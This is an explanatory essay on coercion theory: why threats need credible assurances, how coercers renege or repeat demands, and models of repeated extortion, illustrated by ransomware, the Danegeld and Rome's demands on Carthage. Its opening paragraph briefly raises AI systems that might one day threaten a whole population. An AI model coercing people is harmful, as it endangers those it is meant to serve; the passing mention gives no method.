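# The coercer's commitment problem after a target complies

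## What a threat promises, and when it pays to comply

Coercion is the use of threats to change what somebody does. A mugger may use a knife, a government sanctions or bombers, and a library late fees. The party making the threat is the coercer, and the party being threatened is the target. Most scholars of coercion study how a coercer convinces a target that the harm will come if the target refuses. They pay less attention to how the coercer convinces the target that the harm won't come anyway, or return later, once the target has given in, though no threat works without some answer to this second question. People have asked it about blackmailers, superpowers and, more recently, AI systems that might one day threaten a whole population.

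A threat is meant to give the target a choice, so the target has to believe both that defiance will be punished and that compliance won't be. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to found the modern study of threats, made this point in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears the unspoken half, "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, adds that the victim has to know what the coercer wants and may also need assurance about what the coercer doesn't want.

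A threat is a statement that harm will follow if the target refuses a demand, and an assurance is the promise, spoken or not, that the harm won't follow if the target complies. An assurance is easy to confuse with a reward, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both. To get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, the United States secretly offered to remove its own Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which was a reward. It also pledged not to invade Cuba, which was an assurance because it had been threatening to invade. The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks the pledge mattered more. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book on coercion, he cites historians who found in Russian archives that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept an American letter that didn't include the missile trade. Pauly concedes that this is a minority view of the crisis.

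Schelling also coined the word "compellence" for threatening people to make them do something. The other basic kind of coercion is deterrence, which means threatening people to stop them doing something. A deterrent assurance more or less proves itself. A guard who warns people not to cross a line visibly keeps the promise every minute by not shooting those who stay behind it. The line also shows how much the guard wants. Compellence has neither advantage. "Go back" doesn't specify how far, and the assurance attached to "move back a mile" has to be both that the coercer won't shoot and that it won't then try for a second mile. Schelling could think of only one way to demonstrate this in advance, a long record of keeping one's word, and he remarked in passing that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble.

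A threat or promise is credible, in the narrow sense used here, when the other side believes it because keeping it would be in the speaker's interest when the time comes. Schelling illustrated this with a film scene in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can't tell anybody anything. The captive could also have asked what reason the captain would have to keep him alive once he had talked.

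The difficulty is partly one of timing. The university lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat is a burden to the coercer when it fails to influence the target, because only then does the coercer have to carry it out. The coercer has to honour an assurance only after the threat has succeeded, when it already has what it asked for. The two sides have a commitment problem if both would gain from a deal, but at least one would later do better by breaking it and can't bind itself beforehand to keep it. The coercer is in this position if it would gain by breaking its word once the target has complied and has no way to rule that out in advance.

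### Why the assurance looks automatic

The standard account of commitment problems between states comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so two states would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever outcome a war would produce. Fearon asked why they fight instead.

In his example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can choose to fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and neither will settle for less. Because the fight is worth only $60 to the two combined, any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if the first side wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, then both prefer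 any division that gives the first side more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b* to war. The proof requires only that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided, if need be in money or some other currency.

The argument extends easily to threats. Suppose the coercer demands $55, threatens to fight for everything in dispute, and gets its $55. If it attacks anyway, it trades a certain $55 for a gamble worth $30. A sensible coercer won't hurt a target that has already yielded, because it would only lose by doing so, and a sensible target knows this. In *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), the introduction to the same book, Pauly traces the neglect of assurance to this reasoning. Scholars extended the bargaining model from war to coercion and kept the belief that no one would punish at a loss with nothing to gain.

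This is a good argument, and it's probably why the assurance in so many everyday threats goes unstated. But it holds only if punishing leaves the coercer worse off, no further bargains follow, and the concession doesn't change the balance of strength. Often at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### Four ways to break faith

The most direct way for a coercer to break its promise is to take the concession and do the harm anyway. Some coercers wanted to use force all along and issued the demand as cover. Others find it more trouble to stop than to continue. This happens more easily in compellence, because a compellent threat often convinces nobody until the harm has begun. A gunman can keep his promise by doing nothing, but a hacker who has encrypted someone's files has to restore them.

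Pauly describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which criminals linked to North Korea encrypted the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 to release each one. They made little effort to restore anything, and victims guessed this. After a week about three hundred had paid, a success rate of just over 0.1 percent. Security analysts concluded that the code used in the NotPetya attack a month later contained no working key, so payment could not have recovered the files. Distrust doesn't fully explain WannaCry's low payment rate, since some victims presumably had backups and others lost nothing they valued. Still, few cases show more clearly that a severe and believable threat can earn almost nothing.

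A coercer can also repeat the demand. A blackmailer might take the money, do no harm, and return a month later with the same photograph and the same price. The target hasn't bought what it thought it was buying, and the true price of the first payment includes the later ones it invites. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro put this danger at the centre of their theory in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). In their account, a target considers how likely the coercer is to act if the target resists, and how likely the coercer is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does has nothing to gain by yielding, so it keeps the disputed thing and makes what use of it it can.

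Enlarging the demand is different because the concession itself prompts the coercer to ask for more. Pauly's example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan depended on the United States for about 80 percent of its oil. On August 28 its ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered significant concessions, and on September 3 President Roosevelt responded with two further conditions. Nomura conceded more the next day, but the Americans broke off the talks. In late November, when Japan was again close to accepting terms, Washington presented ten additional demands. Japanese leaders concluded that nothing they did would lift the embargo, and chose war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain a decision by a fanatical and militaristic government, so the episode is better evidence of how enlarged demands look to the target than of what caused the Pacific War. A coercer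 may also enlarge its demand without having acted in bad faith from the start. If a target admits to a secret weapons programme, for instance, the coercer may learn something new and decide that it originally asked for too little.

In the most serious breach, the coercer uses the concession to overpower the target. In the $100 example, suppose the $55 share includes a hill overlooking the target's capital, which raises the coercer's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 90 percent. Fighting is now worth 0.9 × $100 − $20 = $70 to the coercer, more than the $55 it agreed to. Any new bargain must give the coercer at least $70, leaving the target at most $30, which is what fighting was worth to the target at the outset. A target that foresees this does at least as well by fighting while the odds are even.

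Fearon offers Finland in 1939 as a possible case. The Finns refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. A destructive war followed, which both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are the common mechanism behind a family of such bargaining failures, including disputes over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. The size and speed of the shift matter because, as Fearon notes, the conditions for war are restrictive. If the parties can hand over territory in slices so thin that each barely changes the odds of victory, they can keep adjusting the bargain and need not fight.

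Scholars disagree about how often this problem matters. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), conclude that threats are widely useful but that assurances are necessary only where war would result without them, either because power is shifting or because the parties place too little value on intermediate outcomes. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, sets similarly narrow conditions and adds that the target must be unsure how far the coercer's ambitions extend. Cebul and colleagues disagree. They treat a concession that shifts power as an especially stark case of a general problem, which can arise even when the concession leaves the balance of power unchanged, as when the coercer was already far stronger. Part of the disagreement is over what "assurance" means. Kydd and McManus mean public assurances that leaders choose to make and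 would suffer politically for breaking, whereas Schelling treats assurance as part of every threat, even when no one states it. A target can take the unstated kind for granted in many disputes but still need convincing when the concession can't be undone.

Two other failures resemble a broken promise. One is bluffing, where a coercer threatens harm that it won't inflict if the target refuses. A bluffer misleads people about the threat but may still keep its assurance. Cebul and colleagues observe that a state can earn a reputation for dishonesty by bluffing in disputes while keeping every agreement it signs. In Fearon's scheme, bluffing belongs with private information, the other main reason bargains fail. If each party to the $100 dispute is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Better information would solve that problem but not a commitment problem,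 which can arise even between parties who know everything about each other and whose motives never change.

A coercer may also sincerely intend to stop but be unable to control allies who don't. Pauly calls such allies spoilers: they want more from the target than the coercer does and have their own means of punishing it. He treats Israel as a potential spoiler during the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, since it was Iran's adversary and had no part in the talks. It makes little difference to a target who is bombing it, so it should weigh this danger along with the others. Reassuring the target about allies requires the coercer to show that it can restrain them, which is a different task from showing that it can resist its own temptation to cheat.

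### The target's sum

A target weighing up a demand can boil all this down to four numbers. Let *H* be the size of the threatened harm and *C* the cost of conceding, on the same scale. Let *t* be the chance that the harm comes if the target refuses, and *r* the chance that it comes even though the target complies. Refusing then costs *tH* on average. Complying costs *C* for certain plus *rH* on average. Complying is the cheaper course when *C* + *rH* is less than *tH*, or, rearranged, when

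*C* < (*t* − *r*)*H*.

What counts is the gap between *t* and *r*. A coercer who works only on making refusal look dangerous is working on half of it. Suppose that conceding costs 50 and that the harm will follow refusal nine times in ten:

| Harm (*H*) | Chance of harm after complying (*r*) | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 60 | Comply |
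| 100 | 0.5 | 90 | 100 | Refuse |
| 200 | 0.5 | 180 | 150 | Comply |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 140 | Refuse |
| 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 230 | Refuse |

A target can have good reason to comply even if it doesn't fully trust the coercer's assurance. With a harm of 100, it should comply as long as it puts the chance of betrayal below 40 percent. That threshold rises to 65 percent for a harm of 200 and 85 percent for a harm of 1,000. Pauly observes, without the arithmetic, that every concession includes a bet that the harm won't follow, and that targets accept worse odds when the threatened harm is greater. Ransomware victims seem to behave roughly like this. Pauly reports that they are more likely to pay when the ransom is fairly small or when, like hospitals, they can't wait for their data.

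A graver threat can therefore partly stand in for a believable promise, but not when the harm is as likely after compliance as after refusal. In that case, shown in the bottom rows of the table, the gap between the two probabilities is zero, so complying doesn't reduce the expected harm, however large *H* is. If *H* is a million, the target loses 900,000 on average by refusing and 900,050 by complying, because complying adds the loss of the concession.

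A threat gives its target little reason to comply if the punishment will come anyway. Schelling had been relying on the vague threat of his own anger to keep one of his children in line, until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Criminologists call this a problem of marginal punishment. Pauly cites research finding that even if the death penalty deters a first murder, it does nothing to deter a second, and people have long worried that hanging robbers would only teach them to kill witnesses. Iraq faced the same problem in the 1990s. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it implemented their demands or not. Aziz had an obvious motive for saying this, so Saddam Hussein's discussions with his own advisers are better evidence, because he had less reason to pose in front of them. Saddam described the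 choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and he stopped cooperating.

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), Pauly concludes that even highly credible and severe threats can fail when the assurance isn't credible. They can also backfire because, as Schelling warned, an enemy who believes an attack is coming in any case has an added incentive to strike first, and sooner.

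The rule makes some simplifications that matter. In the third row of the table, the harm doubled while *r* stayed at 0.5, but a real coercer may be unable to double the harm without raising *r*. Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the matching assurance less believable, and he extends the worry to steps that make the threat more severe. If whatever doubled the harm to 200 also raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.7, the right-hand side of the rule would be 0.2 × 200 = 40, and the target should go on refusing. The rule also assumes that the harm is the same size whether the target refuses or complies. A target that has given up its border fortifications may suffer far more after complying than it would have by refusing, and it should then count the later harm at its larger value. Repeated and enlarged demands count toward *C*, which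 has to cover everything the target expects to hand over, including what the coercer hasn't asked for yet.

Not every hated opponent warrants a high *r*. The Allies in the Second World War made Hitler no serious offers and from January 1943 demanded unconditional surrender. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* attributes this largely to their belief that no deal with him would be enforceable. But it also notes that long wars of this sort, in which at least one side regards the other as beyond trust, often end in negotiated settlements, so people who call an enemy's word worthless often end up acting as though it had some value.

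### What delay is worth

The calculation so far ignores timing. Harm that follows refusal tends to come quickly, because a compellent threat needs a deadline; Schelling commented that without one "tomorrow never comes." Harm that follows compliance may come much later, and by then the coercer may have lost power or interest, its allies may have deserted it, or the target may have found protection or built up its defences. If such changes avert the later harm with probability *s*, the chance of betrayal used in the rule should be *r*(1 − *s*).

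The target that refused in the second row of the table, facing a harm of 100 and an even chance of betrayal, should comply if it has a 40 percent chance of averting the harm in the time it gains. Its effective *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so its expected loss is 80 if it complies and 90 if it refuses. Any chance above 20 percent would be enough. Delay can also make compliance worthwhile in the hopeless cases at the bottom of the table. A target that thinks betrayal 90 percent likely should still give in to a threat of 100 if it has better than about a 56 percent chance of averting the harm. Once the effective *r* drops below *t*, a more severe threat again strengthens the case for complying. Yielding to a coercer one doesn't trust at all can therefore be rational, because it gives the target time to avert the harm.

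This only works if complying gives the target time that refusing would not. If refusing left it as much time and as good a chance of escape, the same discount would apply to *t*, and the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.24. Time also doesn't always favour the target. The Finns had no reason to think that another year would help them more than the islands would help Stalin, and if a target surrenders its means of defence, its chance of escape may fall each month.

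Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether Libya was right to comply. In 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme. He suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, so he asked repeatedly for assurances that they wouldn't press for regime change, and he received them. In 2011 American and British airpower helped to topple him. Pauly counts this as reneging, and Cebul and colleagues say it "arguably" was. Either way, the harm came eight years later, and Qaddafi could not have known in 2003 that it would come at all. The concession was a blunder only if the programme would have protected him in 2011. Cebul and colleagues describe it as no more than nascent, so he may well have given up little protection in exchange for eight more years in power.

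## Repeated demands and the real price of the first concession

A target that complies to gain time still has to estimate how much it will lose by complying, which depends on whether the coercer comes back. Simple models of coercion exclude repeated extortion, in which the coercer returns with the same threat. In the model that the political scientist Sechser sets out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the coercer makes a demand, the target gives in or fights, and the interaction ends. Sechser acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot, especially counteroffers. A target that complies in such a model loses exactly what the coercer demanded, but it can lose much more if the dispute continues afterwards.

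### Why the coercer comes back

A blackmailer can repeat the threat to publish a compromising photograph after being paid, but not after publishing it. Once paid, the blackmailer still has the photograph and the victim still dreads seeing it in print, so if the first demand was worth making, the second probably is too.

The coercer also learns from a concession. Beforehand it had to guess how much the target feared the harm and how much it could give up. Now it knows the target will concede at least this much, and it can ask for more. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a name they used for the way Soviet planners raised a factory's quota as soon as it had shown what it could produce. Factory managers learned to produce less than they could, and the target of a threat has a similar reason to hide what it would give up. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators in 1939 pointing to a map and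 repeatedly asking the Finns whether they would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw at once why they were being asked and refused to cooperate.

Some concessions also strengthen the coercer, as the hill in the $100 example did. Such concessions can leave the target worse off than the harm it is trying to avoid would. But the price already changes a good deal in the simpler case, where the two sides are as strong after the payment as before it.

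### What a target will pay

Suppose a coercer threatens a harm of size *H*. If the target refuses, the coercer inflicts the harm and the game ends. If the target complies, the coercer does no harm in this round, but returns with the same threat in the next round with probability *p*. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight the target gives to a loss in the next round relative to the same loss now. If *d* is 0.95, losing 100 next round is as bad as losing 95 now.

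It helps to start from the coercer's next visit. The target can refuse then and suffer *H*. A coercer that knows this will push its demands up to the point where the target is only just willing to pay, so the return visit and everything after it will cost the target *H* whether it pays or not. The visit happens with probability *p* and lies one round away, so today it weighs *dpH*. Paying a demand of *x* now therefore costs *x* + *dpH*, while refusing costs *H*. The target should pay only if

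*x* ≤ (1 − *dp*)*H*.

For a harm of 50 and a discount factor of 0.95, this gives:

| Chance that the coercer returns (*p*) | Most the target will pay now | Expected later cost, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 7.25 | 42.75 | 50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 47.50 | 50 |

If the coercer charges the most it can in every round, the expected payments always add up to *H*: *x* + *dpx* + (*dp*)²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *dp*) = *H*. A coercer that is certain to return can collect 2.50 a round forever, a stream worth 50 today. It can't collect the 50 at once, because it can't offer a final settlement and nobody will pay the full price of peace for one round of it.

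A patient extortionist that intends to return may not mind this, since the rent is worth as much to it as the settlement would have been. But a coercer that would have stopped loses 42.75 if the target wrongly puts the chance of a return at 0.9, because it gets 7.25 once and nothing afterwards. Distrust also hurts any coercer whose demand can't be met in instalments. A government that would lose 20 by closing a weapons programme will close it to avoid a harm of 50 if it expects no further demand. If it puts the chance of another demand above about 63 percent, it will keep the programme and take the harm.

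Even if the target is certain that exactly one more demand will come, rather than an endless series, it will still pay only 2.50 now, because it knows that the last demand will be for the whole 50. The coercer also gains little by making demands more often. If the discount factor of 0.95 covers a year and the coercer makes a demand every month, the most it can charge falls to about 0.21 per demand, which adds up to roughly the same amount per year.

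The ratchet effect can reduce the first payment further. Suppose a target fears a harm of 100, the coercer thinks the figure is only 20, and there will be one more demand. If the coercer would ask for 20 next time whatever the target paid now, the target would pay up to 81 now. But the coercer would learn from a large payment that its estimate was too low, and would demand 100 next. The target expects this, so it will pay no more than 5 now.

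A chance of escape lowers *p* just as it lowered *r* in the simpler rule. With *p* at 0.9, a 40 percent chance of escape each round raises the most the target will pay from 7.25 to 24.35. So the target most likely to escape may also be the most willing to pay.

All this rests on strong assumptions. The harm stays the same size and can happen only once, the coercer knows how large it is, and each time the coercer demands the most the target will accept. If later demands are smaller, the target can accept a larger one today. Another assumption is that the coercer punishes every refusal. If it would do so only with probability *t*, *tH* replaces *H* throughout. The last assumption is that *p* is the same whatever the target does, which leaves out targets that refuse one coercer to deter others.

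*The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) models a real-world version of the discounted first demand, in which corrupt officials can raise their price once an entrepreneur has sunk money into a business. Officials who can't commit to future demands need not drive away more entrepreneurs than officials who can, because they can lower the opening bribe to make up for the later ones. But their inability to commit does damage when entrepreneurs can choose their technology, because entrepreneurs then prefer "fly-by-night" businesses, which leave them less to lose when the official returns. A target that expects repeated extortion may therefore rearrange its affairs at a loss that benefits neither side.

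### Threats that bind nobody

The calculation assumes that the coercer will punish refusal and will leave the target alone for at least one round after payment. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, drop both assumptions. In their model, the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. As in the blackmail example, the threatener can carry out the threat only once.

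If a victim knows that carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, the victim can refuse, so the threatener gains nothing by making the threat. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, point out that this remains true even if the threatener can repeat the threat indefinitely.

A threatener that would benefit from doing the harm is more dangerous but also harder to buy off. Suppose a newspaper will give the blackmailer 10 for the photograph, and both sides know that there will be five rounds. In the fifth, the blackmailer has no later payment to lose and will sell the photograph even if the victim pays, so the victim pays nothing. The blackmailer expects this and has no reason to wait past the fourth round, so the victim pays nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Shavell and Spier find that with any fixed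 number of rounds, the victim never pays and the threatener carries out the threat.

The argument starts from the last round, so it fails when there isn't one. Shavell and Spier show that a stream of payments can then be an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by deviating. After each payment, the blackmailer holds back because it expects the next one. If the harm to the victim is 50, the discount factor is 0.95 and a newspaper offers 10, each payment must be at least about 0.53, or the blackmailer will do better by selling to the newspaper. It can't be more than 2.50, or the victim will do better by letting the blackmailer sell. Paying is worthwhile here only because the blackmailer will return for more, the same prospect that kept it from selling a full settlement.

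But a stream of payments is only one possible outcome. If the victim expects the blackmailer to sell the photograph regardless, the victim won't pay, and a blackmailer who expects no payments will sell, so both expectations turn out to be correct. The mathematics doesn't determine which outcome a real pair will reach.

The assumption that the threat works only once also matters. Schwarz and Sonin let the coercer divide the harm into small pieces, or take visible steps that each carry a small risk of war, which they call brinkmanship. Such a coercer can extract a stream of payments even when carrying out the whole threat would hurt both sides. They suggest this is one reason a large conventional arsenal can give a state more bargaining power than a nuclear weapon, which is hard to use in small amounts.

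### Concessions that can't be undone

A target that hands over money can usually refuse the next demand about as easily as this one, but an irreversible concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Suppose the target loses *H* if it refuses today, and a larger amount, *L*, if it complies and the coercer returns. If *p* is the probability that the coercer returns and *d* is the target's discount factor, the most the target will give up now is *H* − *dpL*.

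This number can be negative. With *H* at 50, *L* at 200, the usual discount factor and an even chance that the coercer returns, it is 50 − 95 = −45. The target should refuse even if the thing demanded is worth nothing to it, and the coercer would have to pay it 45 to get it to comply. In general, a target should refuse a demand for something it doesn't value whenever *dpL* exceeds *H*, which in this example means whenever it puts the chance of a return above about 26 percent. When the demand is for money, even a target certain that the demands will never stop would still pay 2.50.

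When a concession would shift future bargaining power, making it in small steps can avoid a war. Fearon (1996) models this process in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states divide a territory over repeated rounds. In each round, one state proposes a new division and the other either accepts it or goes to war, and the winner of the war takes all the territory. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so giving up land now weakens it in the next round, and neither state can commit to making no further demands.

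The two states never fight if they can divide the land as finely as they like, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and a small transfer of land changes the odds of victory only slightly. In each round, the state making the demands takes a slice just small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight. This is usually called salami tactics.

The slices can be very thin. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and each slice is *c*(1 − *d*)² of the whole territory, where *c* is what a war would cost the target, measured in rounds of income from all the land. If a war costs two rounds of income and *d* is 0.95, the coercer takes half a percent each time. If land had no effect on military strength, the coercer would take *c*(1 − *d*), or 10 percent, at once and then stop. So a target does resist harder when a concession would weaken it.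 But starting from an even split, it has still lost the same 10 percent after 20 rounds, and it has lost everything after about 100.

Whether the demands end before that depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of victory. If each percentage point of territory changes the chance of victory by only half a point, a coercer starting from an even split will stop at 70 percent. The target then has 30 percent of the land but a 40 percent chance of winning a war. After subtracting the cost of fighting, that chance is worth exactly as much as the land it still holds, so it won't give up any more. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, where a little extra land greatly improves the odds, the larger state gradually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one. A coercer that wants everything may therefore settle for less if each concession makes the target more willing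 to fight for the rest.

War becomes likely when a concession would shift the odds abruptly, as with the hill overlooking the target's capital. If the coercer would rather fight than accept the present border, only a concession will keep the peace, but a patient target will fight rather than make one that shifts the odds so much at once. Fearon finds the same danger when the states can't divide the disputed object finely enough. In the earlier sum, slicing works because it keeps *L* close to *H*, while a jump widens the gap between them.

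Powell argues that the jump in the odds has to be fairly large to cause a war. In Fearon's model a war does its damage only once, which matters little against an endless future if the states are patient enough, so even a tiny jump can cause one. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a share of what the states are fighting over. If it destroys a tenth, the odds have to shift by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain, and if it destroys a fifth, by at least 25. His general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the power shift, meaning the change in each side's prospects from one round to the next, is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. This version fits the world better, since many borders have rivers and ridges and most of these don't lead to war.

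Gradual concessions may fail for other reasons. Schwarz and Sonin find that a stream of transfers can keep the peace, even as it shifts the balance of power, if an extra unit of wealth is always worth the same to each side, but it may not if the weaker side dreads extinction much more than the stronger side values the last of its land. In the models, both sides also have full knowledge of each other, so the target always knows what the coercer will ask for next, which few real targets know.

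### England and the Danegeld

Rudyard Kipling wrote that once you have paid the Danegeld you never get rid of the Dane, and people have cited medieval England as a warning against appeasement ever since. Between 991 and 1012, King Ethelred repeatedly paid Viking armies to stop plundering his kingdom. "Danegeld" is a loose name for these payments. Svendsen (2019), in *From Raider to Ruler in a Predatory State*, notes that contemporaries called the tribute *gafol* and that the Danegeld proper was a later tax. Project Gutenberg's *The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, a translation of the annals that are the main source for the period, records five large payments:

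| Year | Payment in pounds | Next serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | By 993 |
| 994 | 16,000 | 997 |
| 1002 | 24,000 | 1003 |
| 1007 | 30,000 | 1009 |
| 1012 | 48,000 | 1013 |

The figures are uncertain. For 1007, dot-domesday's *The Vikings Return* gives 36,000 pounds, based on three other manuscripts, and Svendsen describes a long dispute among historians over how far to trust the largest sums. He also reports a payment of 82,500 pounds in 1018, but this was a different kind of payment, because the Danish leader Cnut was by then king of England and used the money to send part of his own fleet home.

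At face value, the figures show a steep rise in the price of peace. In 994 Ethelred paid about 5,000 pounds for each quiet year, and in 1012 he paid 48,000 for one. The formula for repeated extortion gives the same payment every time if the harm and the chance of return are constant. The raiders may have learned how much England could raise, as the ratchet effect would suggest, but the harm they could do had also grown. The Chronicle describes a raid by three ships in 982, and fleets of ninety-four in 994 and a hundred and sixty in 1016. A larger army would have given the king reason to pay more even if nobody had learned anything from the earlier payments.

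The story of the Dane who always returns also combines many coercers into one. After the payment of 994, the Norwegian leader Olaf Tryggvason promised never to come back to England as an enemy, and according to the Chronicle he kept his word. Svendsen adds that Swein Forkbeard, the Danish king who had attacked alongside him, seems to have stayed away until 1003. Other armies came instead. Ethelred may not have been wrong to trust the men he paid, since at least one of them deserved that trust. A target estimating *p* has to account for everyone who might hear that it pays.

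The English did not always keep the peace they had bought, either. In 992, a year after the first payment, the king and his council assembled a fleet to trap the Danes. In 1002, the year of the third payment, Ethelred ordered the killing of all the Danes in England because, according to the Chronicle, someone had told him they were plotting to murder him and take the kingdom. Swein's attack the following year is therefore weak evidence that tribute invites extortion. The raiders' conduct in 1011 is better evidence of bad faith on their part. Ethelred offered tribute and provisions, and the annalist complains that the army went on plundering despite the agreement. It took Canterbury that September and carried off the archbishop.

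Paying may still have been reasonable if the time it bought was useful. The Library of Congress (2021) defends Ethelred's first payment because other English and French rulers had also paid, including Alfred the Great, whose reputation survived it. Svendsen writes that Alfred also invested in defence, and a surviving document lists some thirty fortified places in the system. Ethelred tried to strengthen his defences too. The year after the payment of 1007, he ordered ships from all over England, and by 1009 he had what the Chronicle calls the largest fleet the country had ever seen. Then one of his commanders accused another of treachery. The accused man left with twenty ships, a storm drove eighty others ashore as they chased him, and he burned those eighty. The king went home, and in early August a new Viking army landed at Sandwich, where the fleet had been waiting for it.

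The payment of 1007 gave Ethelred enough time to build a defence, but he lost it through quarrels on his own side. It is harder to say whether he should have foreseen that. Scholars are still reconsidering his reputation, and *Did Ethelred the Unready make optimal choices when paying Danegeld* (2026) treats the payments as a problem of rational choice rather than proof of weakness. The last large payment did no lasting good either. Forty-five ships from the army that received it entered Ethelred's service, but Swein invaded the next year and drove him into exile.

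### Rome's demands on Carthage

Unlike the tribute Ethelred paid, which made him poorer but left him able to resist, Rome's demands on Carthage in 149 BC took away the city's means of resistance. Rome had already beaten Carthage in two long wars, and when it prepared a third, the Carthaginians offered to submit. The Romans first required hostages, some three hundred children from leading families. The Greek historian Appian writes in *The Punic Wars* 16 that the parents felt they were giving up the city itself, because they had handed over their children "without any fixed conditions," and that many predicted the handover would do no good.

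Rome then demanded their weapons, and the Carthaginians surrendered those too. Ancient accounts list armour for 200,000 men and about 2,000 catapults. The consul Censorinus announced the last demand only after they had handed these over. In Appian's version of the speech, he praised the Carthaginians for their obedience and ordered them to move at least ten miles inland, because Rome was going to raze the city. He denied that this broke any promise. Rome had said that Carthage would keep its own laws, and he explained that by Carthage it had meant the people, "not the ground and buildings where you live."

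The order of the demands mattered. Giving up the children left the city's walls intact, but it made the second demand harder to refuse because the parents could now lose their children. Giving up the weapons was an irreversible concession. It also caused a sudden shift in military strength like those in Fearon's model, which would lead us to expect Carthage to fight before disarming rather than afterwards.

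Carthage disarmed because it didn't know what Rome would demand next, whereas the states in the model do know what comes next. In the earlier example, the target would lose 50 by refusing before the concession and 200 from a further demand after it. If it put the chance of that demand below 26 percent, it would disarm for nothing in return. A coercer that plans a ruinous demand therefore has good reason to hide it until the target has complied with the smaller ones. Rome's vague assurance helped because it let the Carthaginians hope that their city was safe, though Rome never said so.

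Appian wrote some three centuries later, and ancient historians commonly composed the speeches in their works, so he may have invented the neat exchange about what "Carthage" meant. The crowd's accurate predictions also look like hindsight. Refusing at the outset would have meant war with Rome, which Carthage might well have lost even with its weapons. The city was in danger either way, so disarming mainly lowered its chance of surviving rather than raising the stakes. Even after surrendering their arms, the Carthaginians shut their gates, made new weapons, and held out for three years before the Romans took the city and destroyed it, which suggests that the arms were probably worth keeping.

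## Why stronger states often fail to get compliance

Carthage gave up its weapons to a much stronger enemy, but modern records suggest that weak states usually don't yield to strong ones. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) cites three studies, published between 1978 and 2003, that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 and 31 percent. The rate depends on how one counts. The book also cites a broader study in which stronger coercers of any nationality got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time.

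### What counts as success

The 36 percent figure comes from the dataset described in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). Sechser searched earlier databases and histories of conflict for cases in which one government explicitly demanded that another change something material, and threatened military force if it refused. He excluded threats made during a war. He also excluded demands to accept something the coercer had already seized, because a target can comply with those by doing nothing. He included bluffs, as well as ultimatums that the coercer hoped the target would reject, because the target often can't tell either from a sincere threat at the time. This gave him 210 episodes.

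| Coercer's position | Episodes | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Did not | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| Did not | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| All episodes | 210 | 87 | 41.4% |

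A threat counts as a success here only if the target complied in full and voluntarily. After Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove his army out. The coalition got what it had demanded, but its threat counts as a failure because it had to use force. The table therefore shows that military strength often fails to get compliance without fighting, not that strength is useless.

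Coercers also choose their disputes. A weak state takes a large risk when it threatens a stronger one, so it probably does this only when it has good reason to expect a concession. A strong state risks less, so it can make threats that are less likely to work. Strong states could therefore have a lower average success rate even if strength made every individual threat more effective. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these are no substitute for an analysis that accounts for other differences between the cases. They don't establish that strength makes threats less effective, but strength clearly doesn't make compliance routine.

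### Cheap threats and large demands

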